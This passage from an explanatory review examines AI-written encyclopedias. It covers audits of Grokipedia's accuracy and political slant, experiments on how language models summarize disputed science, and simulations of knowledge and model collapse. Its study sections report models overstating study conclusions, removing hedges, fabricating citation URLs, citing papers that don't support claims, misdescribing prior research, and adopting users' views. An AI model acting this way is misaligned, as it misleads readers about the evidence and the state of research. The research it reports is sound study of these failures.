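Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, checked individual claims in 1,000 of Grokipedia's articles, again choosing subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers edit most. An LLM extracted up to ten factual claims from each article and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the subject and, separately, with a selection of other websites. It found that Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims and contradicted 1.8%, while the other websites supported 73.4% and contradicted 1.7%.

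Outright errors therefore seem to be uncommon, at least in prominent articles. The remaining fifth of the claims could be true details missing from Wikipedia, fabrications, or a mixture, and this method can't distinguish between them. It also misses much of what matters in a scientific dispute, because the LLM was instructed to skip opinions and hedged statements. For example, it might skip "Some researchers think the supernova data may contain errors" because the statement is hedged. Saeed and Razniewski warn that an article can score well on accuracy and still be unbalanced.

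They ran the same check on articles that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had written without looking anything up. Those did better, with 86.0% of claims supported by Wikipedia and 0.8% contradicted, even though their wording was much less like Wikipedia's. The comparison was not quite equal, because GPT-5 mini's articles averaged about 2,000 words and Grokipedia's about 7,400, and a short article can keep to the best-known facts.

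### Political slant

Mohammadi and Yasseri estimated each article's political slant from the news outlets it cites, using existing ratings of the outlets' audiences. Grokipedia articles that closely resembled Wikipedia's showed little change. Those that differed cited outlets further to the right on average, with the largest shifts in religion, history, and literature and art. However, many articles moved left, and the news sources that Grokipedia cites most still lean left overall. The ratings don't cover journals, which are the main sources for science articles.

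*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the text itself, but for only six pairs of articles, on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. It used a classifier trained on newspaper articles to score each sentence on a left-right scale. Most articles in both encyclopedias leaned left, but Grokipedia's was further right than Wikipedia's on every topic.

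The classifier may be responding partly to subject matter. It labeled as left-leaning a sentence about the number of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School and the calls for federal action that followed. A sentence about rising temperatures might also be labeled left-leaning because left-leaning newspapers print more sentences like it. A score further to the right on climate change could therefore mean that Grokipedia misrepresents the science, or only that it has more text about the cost of energy.

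In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four LLMs to rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favor. The LLMs found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7% of their ratings of Wikipedia. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. They judged that Grokipedia favored politicians on the economic right and that Wikipedia favored supporters of gay rights and immigration. The LLMs agreed much less about how common bias was. Claude called a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek called 87% neutral, and no human raters checked either model's ratings.

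*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) examined whether the slant follows party or ideology. A classifier estimated two probabilities for each sentence in a politician's biography: that its author supports conservatives, and that its author supports liberals. The biography's "lean" is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. The paper compared this lean with a score based on votes for 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress. The score runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Lean rose about twice as steeply with the score on Grokipedia (0.437 per unit) as on Wikipedia (0.210 per unit).

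The gap between the two encyclopedias follows a simple formula:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

Grokipedia's biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 is about 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's, while its biography of a liberal with a score of −0.5 is about 0.05 further left. The shift is zero at a score of roughly −0.3, and many Democrats have scores near that point, so Democratic biographies split almost evenly between moving left and moving right. Nine in ten Republican biographies are further right in Grokipedia.

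Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. But their classifier can't fully distinguish taking a side from describing one, so a biography with more sentences about a senator's conservative positions would also score as more conservative. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia portrays socially liberal politicians less favorably, which fits the suggestion poorly, but they used a worldwide sample and a different measure.

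If Grok had this habit and carried it over to science, its article on a fringe theory would read as though believers had written it, which would be false balance. Nobody has tested this, but one article from the Cornell audit's controversial group fits the pattern. Wikipedia's article on masculism, a men's rights movement, cites scholars who consider it anti-feminist, while Grokipedia's states that the movement's core claims "draw on verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone".

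Most of the audits describe Grokipedia as it was in late 2025. The early figures on length may be out of date, because Vlahos and colleagues found that articles on the politicians they studied shrank from an average of 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the second. The political result has changed less. Koch and Posztos measured almost the same shifts in February and November 2026, before and after the apparent rewrite in March.

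### Wikipedia as the yardstick

All of these audits use Wikipedia as the standard of comparison. The Cornell audit also uses a list written by Wikipedia's editors to class sources as unreliable, which favors Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organization behind Wikipedia, though he states that the research was independent of it.

Some of the findings have passed tests that rely less on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated their analysis with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings of news sites. Sites with good scores supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The worst sites supplied only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the encyclopedias cite. Vlahos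 and colleagues had borrowed their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's rules, so they removed it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

The evidence on slant depends more on the baseline, because if Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia, it could be right-wing or just closer to the center than a left-wing Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite earlier research that found Wikipedia had a modest left-leaning slant, which weakened over time. Vlahos and colleagues cite David Rozado's 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The report found that Wikipedia associates right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment. Prospect magazine describes Wikipedia's neutrality as content fair enough to "survive challenges from multiple viewpoints". By that standard, what counts as neutral depends on the editors'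 viewpoints.

Wikipedia is a better standard for judging Grokipedia on settled science than on contested questions. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found the information 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. Articles on contested medicine appeared weaker. *Complementary and Alternative Medicine on Wikipedia* (Koo, 2014) examined 97 articles and reported that 56% needed substantial improvement. Koo took that figure from Wikipedia's own quality grades, which are also lower for articles that are too short, so it does not measure bias. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) also argues that Wikipedia's problems are concentrated in contested fields, where people have the most to gain from shaping the account.

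Wikipedia is therefore least dependable as a standard for articles on contested scientific questions. None of the audits used specialists' opinions as the standard instead. An auditor could do so by, for example, comparing the space that each encyclopedia gives to each explanation of the Hubble tension with the support that explanation received in polls of physicists. The polls disagree with one another, but they measure expert opinion independently of both encyclopedias.

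### Science articles

At launch, most of Grokipedia's science articles closely followed Wikipedia's. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that those on biology, computing and engineering mostly carried the license notice and stayed close to the original, while Grok had more often rewritten those on biography, history and politics. A reader who looked up an enzyme would usually have found the account written by Wikipedia's volunteers, regardless of Grok's own tendencies.

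There is little evidence about the exceptions, which are the articles that matter most here. In July 2026 Vlahos and colleagues noted that nobody had compared the two encyclopedias for bias in public health or science. No systematic audit of Grokipedia's articles on climate, medicine, vaccines or genetics seems to have appeared since. Apart from the one pair of climate articles in the study by Eibl and colleagues, the only evidence comes from spot checks by journalists and campaigners, who tend to pick articles where they expect to find problems.

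Two of these checks looked at climate change in November 2025. *Musk version of Wikipedia takes different tack on climate* (Waldman, 2025) reported that Grokipedia accepted burning fossil fuels as the root cause of warming but gave space to contrarian views. *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 09* (CAAD, 2025), a newsletter from a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, described how Grokipedia's climate change article did this. The article often cited NASA and the UN's climate panel, but its "Controversies and Alternative Views" section attacked a well-known study of the 97% consensus among climate scientists. It also relied on a newsletter by Roger Pielke, a critic of mainstream climate research, to play down the severity of climate disasters.

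If that description is right, the article stated the cause correctly but also had a section that made agreement about it look doubtful. As with STORM's outlines, a heading about controversy could produce such a section even if no one intended to mislead. CAAD calls the article a deliberate attempt to sell doubt, but the text alone isn't enough to show intent. CAAD also treats the passages on consensus and on disasters as one problem. It is harder to determine how much warming has worsened a particular kind of disaster than whether people cause warming, so a good article might report more disagreement about the first question.

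CAAD found a different fault in Grokipedia's article on battery storage power stations. The article carried a notice that Grok had adapted it from Wikipedia, but it had only 23 sources compared with 125 in Wikipedia's version, so the notice doesn't guarantee that an article kept Wikipedia's sources.

Tom's Guide's *I pitted Wikipedia against Elon Musk’s new Grokipedia* searched both sites for the falsely claimed link between 5G mobile networks and COVID-19. Grokipedia gave a technical overview of 5G and briefly mentioned controversies over its health effects. It endorsed nothing false, but it didn't address the link, so a worried reader would not have learned that the claim was false. Wikipedia explained the claim and refuted it.

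One comparison, Orban's *PEDIA Challenge #1*, favored Grokipedia. It rated the two encyclopedias equally accurate on seven topics but scored Grokipedia higher for quality, 94% to 76%. The result is weak evidence about scientific disputes because Orban published the scores on a personal website and the topics came from fields such as blockchain, space technology and entrepreneurship.

Fact-checkers also make mistakes. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), the PolitiFact review that caught the false line about Feist's father, also wrongly faulted Grokipedia's article on the Nobel Prize in Physics for its account of the order in which the prizes are presented. PolitiFact removed the criticism three weeks later.

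### What the audits can't tell us about other models

One company's model, Grok, writes Grokipedia, following instructions that the company has not published. An auditor who finds a slant can't tell how much of it comes from the model's training, from those instructions or from the websites that Grok consulted. Koch and Posztos say they don't know whether other language models would write the biographies the same way.

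Instructions alone can greatly change the wording of an AI-written article. Saeed and Razniewski had three models write articles as a neutral scientist, a left-leaning author and a conservative author. They found 37 statistically significant differences in vocabulary between these personas on three historical subjects, including the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization, compared with six on quantum physics and a Japanese comic series combined. Accuracy hardly changed with the persona, so a fact check would not have revealed the slant. The result for quantum physics is encouraging, but it comes from counting words on prepared lists, which would probably not show whether an article favored one interpretation of quantum mechanics over others.

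Grokipedia is a poor guide to what another company's model would write, because even successive versions of one company's model can treat the same subject differently. According to the National Center for Science Education's *What We're Up Against*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler found in 2025 that Grok 3 gave a "both sides" answer when asked whether climate change is an urgent threat. Earlier versions of Grok had repeated the scientific consensus, as had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported the same change. The question is not a clean test of accuracy, because whether a threat is urgent depends on values as well as science.

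## Tests of how AI models summarize disputed evidence

The audits of Grokipedia examined finished articles, so they couldn't separate Grok's tendencies from the effects of xAI's instructions or the websites it used. Researchers can better isolate a model's tendencies by giving it one text, or several that disagree, and comparing its output with those sources. Many of these experiments use medical or biological studies, so they are more relevant to scientific disputes than audits of politicians' biographies.

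### Summaries that claim more than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models keep a study's limits when they summarize it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. The other 600 covered 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors.

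Two coders read every text, original or summary, and classed its conclusion as "generalized" if it did at least one of these things:

- made an unquantified claim about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- stated a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the study's participants;
- recommended an action, such as prescribing a treatment.

In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, leaving out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

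The models' summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a generalized conclusion as the abstracts did. Their summaries of full articles had 4.85 times the odds of the human-written Journal Watch summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles. Odds ratios sound larger than the matching difference in percentages. If 20% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries did. LLaMA 3.3's summaries had 39 times the odds of the abstracts and ChatGPT-4o's had nine times, while none of the three versions of Claude differed significantly from the abstracts. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones.

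Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a generalized conclusion. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. They appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts after a plain request and in 80 after the request for accuracy, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, without having tested it, that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of one.

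Under the strict coding rules, a summary that changes "reduced" to "reduces" counts as a generalization even if other research has firmly established the effect, because the coders compared it only with the original text. Journal Watch's writers are also experts writing for experts, so a university press office might not have outperformed the models by nearly as much.

A summary that leaves out a study's limits can overstate or understate a dispute. Suppose one trial finds that a drug works in adults at a high dose, and another finds no effect in children at a low dose. If a model shortens these results to "the drug works" and "the drug doesn't work", readers will see a disagreement that doesn't exist. If it mentions only the adult trial, they may think the question is settled for children too.

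### Doubt lost in rewriting

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which five models rephrased 397 sentences that reported scientific findings and also rewrote them in the style of The New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each new version expressed more or less certainty than the original. Its judgments were closer to the average of a group of human raters than a typical rater's were, though the raters often disagreed.

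Plain rephrasing changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the sentences, depending on the model. Rephrasing in a newspaper style changed it in 44% to 75%. By the same measure, journalists' own sentences about these findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, but the comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims. Three of the five models added certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they removed it, and the other two added and removed it about equally often.

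One of the sentences came from a study of fashion models. The first rewrite below is real, and the second is an invented continuation:

1. The researchers wrote "we find that" a strong social media presence "may be more important" than a contract with a top agency or the looks the industry prefers.
2. An AI rewrite said that a strong presence "can matter more" than either.
3. A further rewrite might say: "Social media matters more than looks in modeling."

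The AI rewrite dropped "we find", which had told readers that the claim came from one study. It also replaced "may be", which expresses doubt, with "can", which implies that the effect happens at least sometimes. Once the next writer drops "can", the text presents something that happens sometimes as a general rule. Each version is so close to the previous one that an editor comparing only those two might approve the change.

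Belem and colleagues also had models rewrite their own output up to five times. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but changes to sentences from radiology reports kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had added certainty to 20% of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many expressions of doubt per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more to remove, though this may not fully explain the difference.

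Larger models did not solve the problem. In the newspaper style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences, compared with 75% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but it added certainty in only 15%, so it must have removed certainty in about 31%. Removing certainty is also an error, because making a well-supported finding sound doubtful can make a settled question look open, which leads toward false balance.

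Instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the sentences still changed. The evidence on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, is contradictory. At the lowest setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalized conclusion, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. The two teams measured different things on different models, so an encyclopedia's developers couldn't safely rely on either result.

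### Sources that disagree

An encyclopedia article usually has to combine several studies, and some may be much better than others. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this, using 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organization whose volunteer experts weigh the evidence on medical treatments. They gave 24 models the studies behind each review and asked whether a given outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the Cochrane experts on 62% of the 284 questions.

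The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when the experts had called the effect uncertain. They tended to give a definite answer that looked plausible, which presents a false consensus. They also did worse when the experts had less confidence in the evidence, even when told to grade each study's quality. Apparently the models accepted the conclusions of weak studies uncritically.

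DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study supported the experts' answer, and 41% when none did. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to judge which answer each study supported. A model that misreads studies individually will probably also misread them together. All 24 models tested are old by now, and the test left out the earlier stages of a review, such as finding the studies.

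In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had three smaller models write short reports from web pages that contradicted one another, on debatable questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each report into separate claims and checked every claim against every page. About half of the claims had at least one page in favor and at least one against. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out conflicts made little difference. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share of claims with pages on both sides fell from 51.3% to 50.2%.

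Liu and colleagues treat these claims as overconfident, meaning that the report left out a position found in its own sources. But a report containing "A found an effect" followed by "B found none" can also score badly, because each statement counts separately. The measure also gives all pages equal weight, so hedging every claim disputed on a conspiracy site could improve the score of a report on vaccines and autism. Training a model to do well on this measure might therefore reduce false consensus on open questions but increase false balance on settled ones.

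Stronger models can also disregard evidence because it is surprising. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, built 48 puzzles about 12 laboratories, some of which had accidentally recorded all their results backwards. A model could work out which records to reverse by comparing the laboratories' reports of the same experiments. The best answer fitted 23 of the 24 pieces of evidence, while a rival answer fitted 22 but agreed better with what a biologist would expect.

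When the puzzles came as bare logic, Claude Opus 5 found the best answer 96% of the time. When the same evidence came as scientific prose, it did so only 27% of the time and mostly chose the answer that biologists would expect. Its success rate rose to 79% when Zeevi and colleagues changed the reported results so that biology no longer favored the rival answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, going from 65% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. (It had also helped write the descriptions of the experiments, which may have made them easier for it to interpret.)

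Claude could evidently do the reasoning, but it often failed to match up the right reports. In a version that asked it to put the evidence into formal terms, adding a sentence that said two laboratories had run each experiment raised its success rate from 44% to 92%.

Choosing the expected answer can be reasonable. A scientist might also distrust a surprising conclusion that rests on one extra piece of evidence, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the evidence count is inherently more scientific. But in a live dispute, the minority position often conflicts with expectations, so a model that favors expected answers could understate the evidence for that position even while citing every relevant paper.

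Adding hedges can also mislead. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers about language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly for only 8%. It typically called a question open while describing earlier papers as having done most of the research.

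Those descriptions were often wrong. The models claimed 43 times that a paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims overstated what the paper covered. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. The error combines a mild false consensus with citations that don't support the text. In an encyclopedia, it would make readers think researchers had nearly answered a question they had hardly begun to study.

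### Research reports and their citations

Deep-research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations, so they are the products most like an AI encyclopedia writer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested several of these agents on debate questions, many of them political or social. Between 55% and 95% of the answers were one-sided, depending on the agent. GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers both to a question framed for a position and to one framed against it. A loaded article title could likewise lead an agent to write a one-sided article.

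Citations often do not support the text. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a 2025 benchmark found that the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with web search. The paper also reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by such systems were fabricated. Benchmarks that assume every address exists will therefore overstate how reliable the citations are.

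*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) warns that a report can have accurate citations and still draw on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. This can happen because what an agent reads early affects what it searches for later. For example, an agent researching the Hubble tension might first open a paper on early dark energy and take its next search terms from that paper. It could end up with ten accurate citations about new physics and none about errors in the supernova data.

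The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that no current benchmark traces a claim from its citation to the passage it relies on and then checks whether the source is reliable. A sentence that correctly reported the CDC's page on vaccines and autism would therefore pass a test of citation support, whether or not the page was reliable.

None of these tests uses surveys of specialists as its standard. The Cochrane comparison comes closest, since each review records a careful expert judgment. But a review gives one conclusion per question and doesn't measure how many specialists would reject it, so the comparison can't show whether a model gave a minority position due weight.

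### Possible causes

One possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to leave out doubts. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which a preference for confident wording emerged after this stage and human raters penalized expressions of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites another study in which models favored decisive answers over expressing uncertainty. The same training can also lead models to adopt a user's view instead of following the evidence.

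However, the evidence for this cause comes mainly from models answering questions, and Belem and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish why models change certainty when they rewrite a text. They tested one other explanation, that a model strengthens claims it already treats as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

Models may also be copying the style of the text they process. Science journalism often drops hedges. The models distorted radiology sentences less, and radiologists have firm conventions for expressing doubt. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated broad, unquantified scientific claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also favored such wording for reporting science, unlike the human participants. A model that rates broad claims as more credible than people do may be less likely to narrow them.

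*SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after LLMs came into use, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed about as common. This fits the idea that AI-assisted writing removes caution, but doesn't prove it. If the idea is right, comparing a summary with its original will catch less of the problem over time, because the original will already have lost some of its cautious wording. Researchers also exaggerate without help from AI. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) examined medical abstracts with "spin", which present results more favorably than the data justify, and found that 22 models tended to carry the spin over into their simplified versions.

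Compression is a simpler cause. A summary has to leave something out, and a sentence still reads well without "in adults over 60" or "may." But Belem and colleagues found that shorter length did not fully explain the added certainty. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that the amount removed matters less than whether a reader can recover the missing context. If an article on dulaglutide left out the dose but linked to the trial, a doctor could look it up.

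When an AI model summarizes several sources, the order and number of search results can affect the summary more than the quality of the studies. Search engines mainly return pages that match the query, and a page about a badly designed trial can match it perfectly. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a test in which agents favored evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. Repetition is a poor guide to the strength of evidence when websites copy from one another.

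In one example from Liu and colleagues' paper, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts in its sources and asked it to reconsider, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing gum was illegal.

### What newer models do better

AI models now fabricate information less often in at least some tasks. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared models with specialists assessing papers on whether microbes cause cancer. Fabrications were infrequent and came mostly from smaller models. Omissions were more common, but most were differences in emphasis or detail. It may have helped that the models worked from structured forms with explicit criteria, whereas an encyclopedia writer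 would usually have more freedom.

Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reported on a *Nature* study in which experts preferred literature summaries by OpenScholar, a model built for this task, to those by PhD students and postdocs. Each OpenScholar summary cost less than a penny. This is evidence for AI authorship, but an overall preference doesn't show whether the summaries kept every caveat or minority view.

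More capable models have not been better at reporting what remains unknown. When Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers, the more capable ones made more accurate yes-or-no judgments, but the gap between those judgments and their ordinary answers was wider. The correlation between capability and the size of this gap was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Zyskind then used a fixed template to build new answers from the models' own judgments and their separate checks of the papers. The new answers for GPT-6 Astra stated plainly that the question was open in 95% of cases, up from 8%. The model already had the information, so the problem was in how it wrote its answers.

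## Models and simulations of how AI writing could narrow opinion

If the same LLM writes most of the world's reference works, it may overstate the same finding in all of them, and readers who compare them will see the same claim in each. The effect on opinion would take years to observe, so researchers have mostly studied it with equations and simulations. The results depend on assumptions, some of which fit encyclopedias poorly.

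### Shared errors

Suppose 100 textbooks each include an estimate of the percentage of physicists who attribute the Hubble tension to measurement errors. If the authors' mistakes are unrelated, the high and low estimates mostly cancel out, and the average is far more accurate than a typical estimate. But if the authors all relied on the same misleading survey, the average is no more accurate than a single estimate.

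A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling covers the cases in between. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two books, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the errors are all of similar size, n books are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation (r) | Value of 100 textbooks | Value of a million textbooks |
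|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so printing more books soon stops helping.

When one LLM writes every book, the correlation between the books' errors, r, rises because they share the same training data and habits of summarizing. The higher correlation can outweigh a gain in accuracy. Suppose human authors are typically off by 20 percentage points, with r at 0.1, and an LLM is off by 10, with r at 0.9. A student with a single textbook is better off with the LLM's, but the average of 100 human textbooks is off by about 6.6 points, compared with about 9.5 for 100 LLM textbooks. Few people average textbooks, but teachers and reviewers notice when two books disagree, and they lose that warning when both books make the same error.

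Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on this and two similar tasks. The study counted disagreement with the majority of 100 people as an error, so some errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

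More accurate models may also make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

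Nobody seems to have estimated r for encyclopedia articles, written by either people or AI. It is certainly above zero for human textbooks, since their authors attend the same universities and borrow from the same earlier books. The concern is that r will rise from moderate to high.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Kish's formula describes a set of texts at one moment. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated what happens over time when people can choose between AI content and their own research, which takes more resources.

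Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The simulation has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds:

1. In each round, a person does full research, uses AI at a discount, or learns nothing.
2. Full research yields a random point from anywhere on the curve. AI yields a point from the middle only, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
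3. The 100 most recent points, from either method, make up public knowledge.
4. People earn more the further their point moves public knowledge toward the true curve, and they use past earnings to decide which method is worth paying for.
5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes public knowledge to be everything there is to know. The AI then cuts the tails off this narrower curve.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. When AI was no cheaper than full research, the distance after nine generations was 0.09. A 20% discount raised it to 0.22, which is the source of the paper's headline result that public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth. A 50% discount raised it to 0.40. (The paper calls this last increase 3.2-fold, but its own distances imply more than fourfold.)

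People in the simulation can prevent the collapse. Rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, so people who quickly notice this go back to full research. The loss gets worse over time only if the simulation includes successive generations. Without them, public knowledge loses at most the tails that the AI leaves out. Peterson draws three practical conditions from this: people keep seeking out unusual perspectives, AI systems don't rely on one another's output, and AI content represents the full range of views as well as possible. A chatbot that answers "monetary policy" when asked what causes inflation gives a true answer but leaves out the other main schools of economic thought.

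The size of the effect depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.75 standard deviations removes more than 40% of the curve, so an AI encyclopedia that applied it would omit far more than fringe ideas. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which removes roughly 5%, the effect was minimal. Whether the simulation predicts a serious problem therefore depends on how much real models leave out, which researchers can measure.

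Two other assumptions affect how well the simulation fits reference works. People in the simulation profit from correcting public knowledge, much as an inventor profits from a patent, but someone who finds a neglected theory and adds it to an encyclopedia usually earns nothing. Real people may therefore do less to prevent a collapse than those in Peterson's simulation. The simulation also treats everything in the tails as part of the truth, so any loss from them counts as harm. But the tails of opinion about vaccines include the false claim that they cause autism, and an encyclopedia would improve by giving that claim less prominence.

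### AI trained on AI output

The people in Peterson's model choose what to learn from, whereas developers choose an LLM's training data, which increasingly includes text by earlier LLMs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible result called "model collapse", in which models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare content and later produce text that barely resembles the original data.

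Rare content can disappear by chance alone. If one text in 1,000 mentions a minority theory, and a model reproduces this rate perfectly, there is still a 37% chance that none of 1,000 texts it writes will mention the theory. In that case, a new model trained only on those texts can't pass the theory on, and neither can any later model trained only on the new model's output. A view that half the texts mention faces almost no such risk.

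Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a replacement for that text, trained the next version on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

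Later work confirmed that keeping human text makes a large difference. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed mathematically, for a simple type of model, that errors keep growing if each generation's output replaces the earlier data but stay below a fixed limit if new data are added to the old. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% of real data changes the outcome. The web mostly accumulates text, and leading models have become much more capable since 2024, so AI encyclopedias are unlikely to degrade into nonsense. But even if average error stays limited, models could still drop a theory that has only a dozen supporters.

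It may also become harder to tell whether the ideas in a text came from a human. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies and then writes the article themselves. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, although its substance came from the model. Writers who all rely on Google's top results also narrow what people read, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. A rule requiring human authors would not prevent this form of circular sourcing.

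### Feedback between people and AI

People who read AI-written accounts also write the text and give the ratings that developers use to train later models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback loop could make a whole population confident in a false belief that new evidence can no longer change.

In the mathematical version, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes measurements and tells an AI system what they currently believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the report already reflects that person's own measurements, so the person counts those measurements twice. Each person then tells the AI their new, more confident belief, and the double counting continues.

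The outcome depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Beliefs lock in if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the left side is 0.81, and the group eventually finds the right number. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, and confidence grows so fast that later measurements hardly count. The group then almost certainly settles on a wrong number, though the error could be tiny. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so the threshold may not be as easy to cross with millions of users as it looks.

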